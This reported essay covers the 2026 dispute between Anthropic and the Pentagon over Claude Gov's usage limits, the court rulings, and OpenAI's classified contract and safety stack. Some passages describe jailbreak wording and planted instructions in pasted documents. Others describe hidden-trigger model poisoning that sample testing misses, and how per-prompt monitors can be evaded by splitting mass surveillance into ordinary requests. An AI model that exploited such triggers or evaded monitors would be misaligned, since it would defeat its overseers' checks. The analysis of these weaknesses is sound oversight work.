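The usage policy changed more than the other layers, at least on paper. In June 2024 the exceptions covered only intelligence analysis. By January 2026 the Pentagon's partners had agreed to a policy that also allowed offensive cyber operations and "certain" intelligence collection, though the court did not specify which kinds. The permitted uses had clearly expanded, but Anthropic didn't necessarily reverse itself on cyber operations, because a lawful attack by a state may never have counted as "malicious" in the company's sense.

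For most of Claude Gov's existence, its users faced more prohibitions than accounts of the contract dispute imply. In the March 2026 order, the court wrote that Anthropic's government usage policy contained "broad restrictions", which would have ruled out both of the uses later in dispute. This suggests that general clauses covered them, and perhaps that the policy named neither. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions during negotiations that began in autumn 2025, and the dispute was about the two it kept.

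Many users may also never deal with Claude directly, because defence contractors build it into their own products and can add their own instructions or filters. An officer who gets a refusal from such a product may be unable to tell whether it came from Anthropic's training or the contractor's software.

### How a new model reaches the network

Anthropic trains the new model and supplies it to the Department or to a prime contractor. While the cloud providers and the Department test it, Anthropic can only respond to their feedback and requests. If the Department approves the model, the new version completely replaces the old one.

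The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that a deployed model cannot degrade or change on its own, and that Anthropic has no remote access to it. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, had warned in his memorandum of 2 March 2026 that Claude might "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but new data can affect only the next model Anthropic trains.

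Having to replace the whole model makes small repairs slow and expensive. If Anthropic trains a new version to stop Claude Gov from wrongly refusing a certain kind of document, that version may also behave differently on thousands of other tasks, so testers have to evaluate it again.

The same delay applies when Anthropic wants to make the model safer. Suppose someone discovers wording that gets Claude to ignore its training. On the public service, Anthropic can adjust a classifier to catch it, possibly within hours. On the classified network, the weakness stays until the Department approves a new model or whoever runs the system adds a filter. People with access to that network have passed a background investigation, which reduces the risk that they will exploit the weakness. But this screening doesn't help if the harmful wording is in a document an honest analyst pastes in.

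The Department's tests should be fairly good at finding unwanted refusals, since these appear as soon as someone gives the model the relevant task. They are less reliable for hidden behaviour, because testers can try only a sample of prompts and a developer could in theory train a model to misbehave in response to a rare phrase that no tester would think of. The government's lawyers raised this possibility, calling it "model poisoning", but offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss it. They did not claim that the Department's audit of its existing Anthropic technology had found anything, and they conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

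### What the evidence rests on

Most of this account comes from Anthropic. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, gave a sworn declaration when the company asked for an injunction in March 2026, and a fuller one for the August ruling. The court relied on him for information about the monitor and its hidden scores, the contents of the usage policy, the testing, the replacement of models and the absence of remote access. Kaplan said in his declarations that the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that Claude Gov can analyse documents marked "Top Secret".

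The government did not rebut these statements in that court. It did not claim that Michael's memorandum created a dispute about whether Anthropic could reach deployed models, and its lawyers used Ramasamy's description of the testing in their request for judgment. They objected that Anthropic should have sent his declaration to the Department instead of filing it in court. The judge replied that Anthropic did not know the government's reasons for acting until after it sued.

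The government's silence is good evidence that Anthropic has no remote access to these systems. The Department and its contractors run them, so they could have shown any connection back to Anthropic, and doing so would have helped the government a great deal. The government might have been reluctant to describe a classified network in public, but it filed its entire administrative record on the public docket and did not claim that secrecy limited what it could say.

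The same silence is weaker evidence on questions that only Anthropic can answer. The Department can observe what Claude Gov refuses, but it can't easily tell what Anthropic trained the model to do or why. Ramasamy also said that Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. That may well be true, but a supplier can't easily know what its customers complain about among themselves, particularly when it can't see them using the product.

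### The "kill switch"

In his memorandum, Michael raised the possibility that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March 2026 he went further, declaring it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the time of the August ruling, the government's lawyers had written that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The judge treated the fear of a mid-operation shutdown as unfounded.

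Anthropic made the same technical argument in the Washington case. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the appeals court in April that after deployment it had no visibility into its technology, no technical means of controlling it and no kill switch. It added that the Pentagon could test models before using them.

The appeals court nevertheless upheld the Department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, under a different and broader statute. On the kill switch, the court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's finding that the Department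 reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's litigation tracker, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed as ongoing in November.

The two courts reached opposite results, but their accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot stop a copy of Claude that is already running on the Department's systems, but it could train the next version to refuse a task that the current one performs.

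The two courts differ on how much protection the Department gets from controlling deployment. The California judge pointed out that the Department can test a new version and reject it. That would keep a bad model off the network, but it would leave the Department with an old model that would soon fall well behind, because AI models improve so quickly. The appeals court was right that refusing every new version is not a workable long-term plan. Still, this gives Anthropic the kind of slow commercial leverage that many suppliers have over their customers. Anthropic could not use it to interrupt an operation under way.

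Anthropic could also stop providing new models and technical help. During the dispute, however, it offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the Department needed to switch to another supplier and the company had permission to continue. The offer suggests that the engineers' help was still useful to the Department, even though the deployed models could run without Anthropic.

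The government had much quicker ways to cut off access. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, then suspended Claude on its shared AI platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it, and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders asked for firewall blocks. These cases may not have involved Claude Gov models on classified networks, but the agencies evidently did not need Anthropic to turn anything off.

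### Who would notice a breach

Anthropic does not see the prompts or risk scores on the Pentagon's systems, so it could not itself detect a breach of its policy there. In 2024 it promised to regularly evaluate its government partnerships and their impacts, but for Claude Gov it would have to rely largely on what the agencies and contractors chose to tell it.

Seeing the scores might not help much anyway. An automated system could give Claude one person's messages at a time and prompt it to summarize that person's political contacts. A single prompt like this could come from a lawful investigation of a foreign agent. A million such prompts about Americans would plainly violate the policy, but a monitor that scores prompts one by one could rate each of them as ordinary.

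Lethal autonomous warfare is just as hard to detect from Claude's inputs and outputs alone. Claude might receive an image and reply that it shows a missile launcher, and the reply would be the same whether an officer checks it before anyone fires or another program passes it straight to a weapon. To tell which happened, an auditor would need records from the whole system, and the Department controls those records.

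In practice, Anthropic would probably learn of a breach from a contractor, an official or the press. In the one recorded case of the company asking about a particular use, Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny recounts that press reports Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Amodei later told the Department that Anthropic had no objection.

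Michael used this question as an argument for excluding the company. A developer in Anthropic's position can't check for itself whether a customer is following the policy, and if it asks, the customer may take the question as a threat to withdraw support. If Anthropic did find a breach, its most direct claim would be against the partner that had accepted the policy, and the model would keep running during the legal dispute.

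### Who could use it

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, only people in classified environments could use it. With rare exceptions, those people need security clearances, but a clearance alone did not give them access to this looser model. Their agency or its contractor also had to supply it on the classified network. Anthropic had likewise framed its 2024 exceptions around selected agencies and their legal authority, and set no condition on individual users' clearances.

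In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement that, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government, covering civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts. This fits much less well with the idea that Claude Gov is for cleared users on classified networks, since many people who work in those places have no clearance and never use a classified network. Claude had received its authorisations for sensitive unclassified data two months earlier, so it could lawfully run on the systems they do use. If they were to get the same model as the intelligence agencies, access to it did not depend on having a clearance.

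It is unclear whether the civilian agencies had the same model. The court calls the product "Claude Gov", but the Department of Veterans Affairs called its version "Claude for Government" when it suspended access in March 2026, and the Department of Health and Human Services referred to "enterprise Claude". These may be loose names for one product, or the civilian agencies may have had a version closer to the commercial model, with its refusals intact. The agreement was an offer, and the court did not say how many people in any branch accepted it.

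## The "any lawful use" rule and Anthropic's exclusion

An analyst with a security clearance and an account on a classified network can open Claude Gov, but what they may use it for depends on the law, the Department of War's orders and the supplier's contract terms. Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses even where the law might allow them. In January 2026 the Department decided that no AI supplier's terms should rule out lawful uses, and within nine months it had moved most of its classified work from Claude to other companies' models.

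An "any lawful use" term lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, with no further limits from the developer. The Department's own lawyers usually decide what counts as lawful, and outsiders can rarely challenge those decisions when the work is classified. The term changes only what the contract permits, so a model trained to refuse some lawful task will still refuse it after both sides sign.

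### The memorandum and Anthropic's two limits

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order was in a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, under a heading that ended "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

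The Department had already made this demand in autumn 2025, when Anthropic was discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. It told the company to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its policy for Pentagon work had always contained both bans, so neither was a new condition.

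Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it believed Claude could not yet do it reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That objection could lapse as models improve. The D.C. Circuit describes a possible example, in which Claude independently classifies an object as a military target, determines that the criteria for attacking it are satisfied and launches the strike.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mostly that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold travel records, old addresses and public posts for a million Americans. Its analysts could read only a small fraction of these records, so most people would keep some privacy. A model could turn the whole collection into a million profiles without any change in the law. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect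 more information about Americans than its user intended.

A supplier has more standing to argue about its model's reliability than about whether surveillance law is adequate. Anthropic knows a good deal about where Claude fails, and a customer should want to hear it. The company has no special authority on surveillance law, and the Department can fairly reply that Congress writes the law. Amodei told Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits arose from Anthropic's understanding of its models, "not second-guessing" the Department's expertise. That describes the weapons limit better than the surveillance one. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which is a good reason for a company to turn down business but has little to do with how the model behaves.

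### Why the Pentagon refused any supplier's limits

In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking "an operational veto" through terms stricter than the law. Part of the complaint was about who has authority over the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that this authority belonged to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", as the trade news site MeriTalk reported.

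The other part was practical, since a commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will be available. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Department, writes of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. Anthropic's limits could well cause such uncertainty, because neither "mass surveillance" nor "lethal autonomous warfare" has an obvious boundary, and an officer can't stop halfway through an operation to argue about what the terms cover.

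Michael's most specific evidence was a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions may be accurate, since offering exceptions by phone is a concession in a contract negotiation even if it isn't much use to someone with minutes to act.

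### From the ultimatum to the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said the Department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not say Claude was insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

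Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for threats such as sabotaged equipment. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the Department to keep and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Department and others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a firm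 selling boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that part of the order.

The supporting analysis came afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two separate statutes. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, the day that Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. (Bot Mutiny, summarising the appeals court's opinion, dates this order to 6 March.)

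Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic told the appeals court that this contradicted the claim that the company was a danger. But removing an important system overnight can be riskier than leaving a doubtful one running for a while, which weakens this argument.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under the newer statute. The two laws are worded similarly, but a few differences turned out to matter.

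| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The Department's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
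| Court | Northern District of California, in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

The courts had already reached different results in the spring. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the case summary, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict. As a result, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

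### The San Francisco judgment

In her final ruling, Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms.

She also found that the Department had skipped safeguards that Congress and its own regulations required. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would suffice, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that none would, but nothing in the record discussed any alternative. An obvious one was to cancel the contracts for Claude in the ordinary way, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael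 wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

On the constitutional claims, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Michael had complained in the memorandum that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Judge Lin added that the government didn't later seem to fear sabotage by Anthropic, since officials were discussing with the company how to use its newer Mythos model.

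Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose its AI supplier and to end its contracts lawfully, and she did not order it to accept Anthropic's limits. So even if Anthropic won completely, the "any lawful use" rule would remain a condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

### The Washington decision and the dissent

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read section 4713 much more broadly, largely because of how they defined its verbs. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On that reading, the section can apply to a supplier that has no bad motive. Anthropic controls how Claude behaves and uses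 that control to withhold some functions.

The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably make "a clean break" (quoted in Bot Mutiny) instead of examining every prime contractor's every use of Claude. It treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because the Department sent its reasons on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. It also deferred considerably to the Department on national security. This was unsurprising, because Katsas and Rao had questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

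Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so requires deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor willing to enforce limits that the Department finds unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

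The dissent seems to have the better argument, because the majority's definition has no obvious limit. Nearly every software company controls how its product works and withholds some uses in its licence. A map supplier that refused to license its data for targeting would meet the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related complaint that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats. In the majority's favour, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list.

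### Where the rulings conflict

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Both courts accepted that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, so they differed only over its power to shape later models. Lin thought the Department's tests addressed that concern, while the majority treated restrictions trained into a model as the manipulation that section 4713 describes.

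The two courts also differed in how they described the Anthropic executive's question about Claude's role in an overseas operation. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred that use, which left the Department unsure that the model would perform. Nothing in Lin's record showed Anthropic trying to stop it. On that evidence, "dispute" is a strong word, though the Department could reasonably have wondered what would happen next time.

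They disagreed most sharply over why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Department signed a large agreement with it in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Department moved against the company only when Anthropic rejected the contract term, so the majority concluded that the Department acted because of the refusal.

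The timing can't settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and the public criticism. The government's argument in San Francisco is also hard to reconcile with the majority's account. Its lawyers wrote that the Department feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided exclusion by signing. If so, the refusal wasn't the only reason for the exclusion.

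The government probably had a mixture of motives. The courts were also reviewing different actions. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon would exclude a supplier from its own systems, but it doesn't easily explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's private business.

### Appeals

The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain for now. Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing by the full court, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because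 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, especially since appeals courts deny most such petitions.

The government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. The summary of the D.C. Circuit case, last updated in mid-November, mentions no settlement.

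### Moving the work off Claude

Michael said that by 10 September 2026 the Department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other suppliers. The original 180-day deadline had passed at the beginning of that month, so the migration was slightly late if the deadline still applied. Lin's March order had blocked part of the legal basis for the removal but expressly allowed the Department to change suppliers.

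The figure needs some caution because Michael had argued for the exclusion and had an interest in showing that it was going well. Ninety per cent could also refer to systems, users or tasks, which would be quite different achievements. Offices tend to move their simplest work first, so the last tenth could take much longer than its share suggests.

Even so, Hegseth seems to have been half right in February when he said the Department had many other suppliers. It could replace Claude, but this took more than six months. A new model has to pass the Department's tests. Instructions that worked well with Claude may work badly with a competitor's model, and contractors that built products around Claude have to alter them. Trade associations told Lin that their members were having to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would make it lose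 between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers.

The change was slow, but it was not an emergency because the delivered copies of Claude kept working in the meantime. A customer that keeps a second model tested and ready could switch much faster.

The episode also suggests that a clearance alone does not give users access to a model with looser restrictions. Analysts kept their clearances, accounts and need to know, but lost Claude Gov when their offices switched away from it because of a disagreement over two contract terms.

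### Is a developer's limit a veto?

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Department's systems, but an honest customer would still keep to the contract. If military lawyers told a commander that Anthropic's terms barred a use, the commander would presumably not use Claude for it. To that extent, the Pentagon had a point that Anthropic held a veto. Only Anthropic could grant an exception for a prohibited use, and Michael's story about the telephone call shows how awkward that might be.

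Even then, Anthropic could withhold only Claude. The Department could use another company's model, older software or people for the same operation. It could also refuse the terms before signing and buy elsewhere, as it eventually did. Hegseth called this a veto over military decisions, which equates losing one tool with losing the power to decide. His description is more accurate when the tool is harder to replace. If the network had no comparable model, a ban on using Claude for some task might effectively prevent the task for several months.

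Trained refusals are a better argument for the Pentagon, because they can stop a lawful task even when the contract allows it. But public models from OpenAI and Google refused more of the EdgeRunner veterans' questions than Claude did, so if trained refusals make a supplier a security risk, those companies probably qualify too. The majority in Washington did have another reason to worry about Anthropic, which had just refused to give up two limits and might have trained later models to follow them.

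An "any lawful use" term wouldn't remove that risk, since a developer could sign it and still deliver a model that refuses lawful work. A contract could address the risk more directly by requiring the developer to disclose what it trained the model to refuse and letting the Department add checks for those refusals to the tests it already runs on each new model.

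## OpenAI's classified agreement and the disputed refusal clause

On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War to run its models on classified networks. OpenAI accepted an "all lawful purposes" term of the kind Anthropic had turned down, but announced that the deal protected both of Anthropic's limits and a third limit of its own. The term is hard to reconcile with those limits unless other clauses narrow it or OpenAI can technically block some lawful uses. OpenAI says it has both protections.

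Earlier that month, OpenAI had agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where the Department also wanted "all lawful uses". Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept that deployment. OpenAI moved faster on the classified agreement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on 2 March that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to an AFP report on Space War, and said the company would amend the deal.

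### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses, which the company calls red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning computers inside drones, vehicles or other equipment in the field. OpenAI runs the safety stack, its term for the technical safeguards around a model, and can update its safety classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models. Cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop", though OpenAI doesn't explain what they do. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Department breaks the terms.

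The published terms mention clearances only for OpenAI's own staff. They set no clearance requirement for users, presumably because the Department already decides who has an account on a classified network.

OpenAI argues that cloud hosting by itself rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model on board. Cloud hosting does make some of them impractical, such as a drone that has to keep choosing targets after an enemy has jammed its radio. But a model in a data centre could still pick a target from satellite images and send the coordinates to a missile launcher without anyone checking them, and the missile itself would need no AI. Only the contract or the safety stack could prevent weapons of this kind.

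### Which limits go beyond existing law

OpenAI published two paragraphs of contract language in February and two more sentences in March. The Department already had to obey the law, so a clause adds a restriction only if it forbids a lawful use.

| Subject | What the clause requires | Beyond existing law? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | No |
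| Other high-stakes decisions | The system may not take over decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | No |
| Testing | Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that use AI need rigorous testing before deployment, under a 2023 Pentagon directive | No |
| Private information in intelligence work | The Department must follow the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, an executive order and its own directives | No |
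| Monitoring Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Probably not |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only what the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws permit | No |
| Domestic surveillance (March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Unclear |
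| Purchased data (March) | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with commercially acquired personal information | Probably |

The weapons clause depends entirely on rules outside the agreement. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main Department policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Department decides what is appropriate. If it decided that a certain weapon could choose its targets without a person approving each strike, the clause would let OpenAI's model direct that weapon. Anthropic's limit would have barred this regardless of Department policy.

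OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Department could not free itself by rewriting a directive. That would be a real limit, though it would go beyond the law only after the law had changed. In the published wording, only the sentence on testing supports OpenAI's reading, because it cites Directive 3000.09 with its date. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which the Department's lawyers would probably read as the policy in force at the time. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" don't fix a version of either law, because they are part of the laws' names and Congress has amended both many times. An unpublished clause may fix the date for all of these rules.

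The surveillance terms improved more between February and March. The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring", a description few government lawyers would apply to their own agency's programme. The March text covers commercially acquired data, such as location records that an agency buys from a broker. Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI official, had told a user of X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse such data at scale. The Intercept (2026) called this false, at least on the Pentagon's own view of the law, and cited a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If The Intercept is right, the March text forbids something the Pentagon could otherwise do, which makes it the strongest limit in the published contract.

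The new language still has gaps. It covers only "deliberate" surveillance, but US intelligence agencies have long collected Americans' messages incidentally while targeting foreigners, then searched them. "Tracking" and "monitoring" also suggest continuous activity, so an official might argue that a single request for the names of everyone at a protest is neither. The sentence also describes what "the Department understands" the limit to mean, whereas an ordinary prohibition would begin "the Department shall not". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the new language was better but said the word "intentionally" left the government a large loophole.

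Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested to The Intercept that OpenAI might know its red lines are fake and want the good publicity, or might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. Another, less damning possibility is that the Pentagon may have had no plans to do what the red lines prohibit, so neither side saw much reason to delay the deal over the wording. In that case, the loose wording would matter only if the Pentagon's plans changed.

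### The exclusion of the NSA

On 2 March OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. An NSA analyst therefore cannot use it even with a Top Secret clearance, while an Army officer with only a Secret clearance may be able to.

The exclusion does not appear in the contract wording OpenAI has published. OpenAI's post said serving these agencies would take "a new agreement", but Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). A modification would probably be easier, since the classified agreement was itself a modification of a 2025 contract. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers intelligence officers on the staffs of military commands. Poulson reports that OpenAI has a separate $3.5 million contract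 with US Cyber Command, which has traditionally shared a commander with the NSA.

Intelligence agencies can still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Top Secret cloud. OpenAI has not said that it runs a safety stack there. The exclusion may therefore keep the NSA from using the service OpenAI supervises most closely, but let it use a similar model through Microsoft.

### Running a safety stack on a classified network

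A classified cloud has no ordinary connection to OpenAI's offices, so someone has to bring updates in through the network's security checks, and someone with a clearance has to work inside. OpenAI's cleared researchers could do this work. One of them might read a flagged prompt, decide whether the classifier was right to flag it, and adjust the classifier. OpenAI had promised a smaller version of this arrangement at Los Alamos.

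Even a cleared researcher might not be allowed to see the prompts, because the Department can decide that the researcher has no need to know. Prompts from some special programmes might be off limits to everyone at OpenAI. The company says the arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but that verification depends on how much the Department lets OpenAI's staff see.

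Even so, OpenAI would have far more control over a running model than Anthropic, whose monitor on Pentagon systems cannot block a prompt or report its scores to Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's, and that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Dario Amodei dismissed OpenAI's approach as "safety theater".

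Both companies had a commercial interest in this argument, and each was right about a weakness in the other's deal. Anthropic's contract had firm bans, but the company could not see whether anyone obeyed them. OpenAI says it can see some of the use, but most of its bans only repeat the law. "Theater" fairly describes most of the published clauses. It describes the safety stack less fairly, because the stack might stop misuse that Anthropic could not have detected, although no outsider has reported seeing it work on a classified network.

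The stack would also work better for some red lines than for others. A classifier that compares many requests from the same account could detect someone compiling profiles of thousands of Americans. But like Claude Gov's monitor, it couldn't detect whether an officer had checked a target before a weapon fired.

The contract may limit what OpenAI can block. The company says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but the Department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", and Tillipman asked which provision would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful use. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts* describes a belief on both sides that the lawful-use wording would make it illegal to design a stack that deliberately refuses lawful and otherwise safe requests. If that is right, OpenAI has much less discretion than it claims. OpenAI could reply that the lawful-use sentence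 also requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and that its safety stack is one of these.

It is odd that the Pentagon accepted this arrangement. Anthropic had no technical means of interrupting an operation, despite Michael's warnings. A company that runs live classifiers may well have the means, and a badly tuned classifier could interrupt an operation by accident. OpenAI seems to fit the statute better than Anthropic does under the D.C. Circuit majority's broad definition of "manipulate". The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted the lawful-use term. Or it may have kept a right to override the safety stack, in which case OpenAI has overstated its control.

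### The released contract papers

Some of the contract became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The lawsuit produced more than 400 heavily redacted pages covering the contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in 2025, along with later modifications.

OpenAI's third modification, P00003, lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company was to deliver. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the text defines these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The text gives no examples of requests the models should stop refusing. OpenAI and the government signed their agreement to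 P00003 on a separate document dated 6 February.

OpenAI denies accepting this wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Department had proposed the language in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it.

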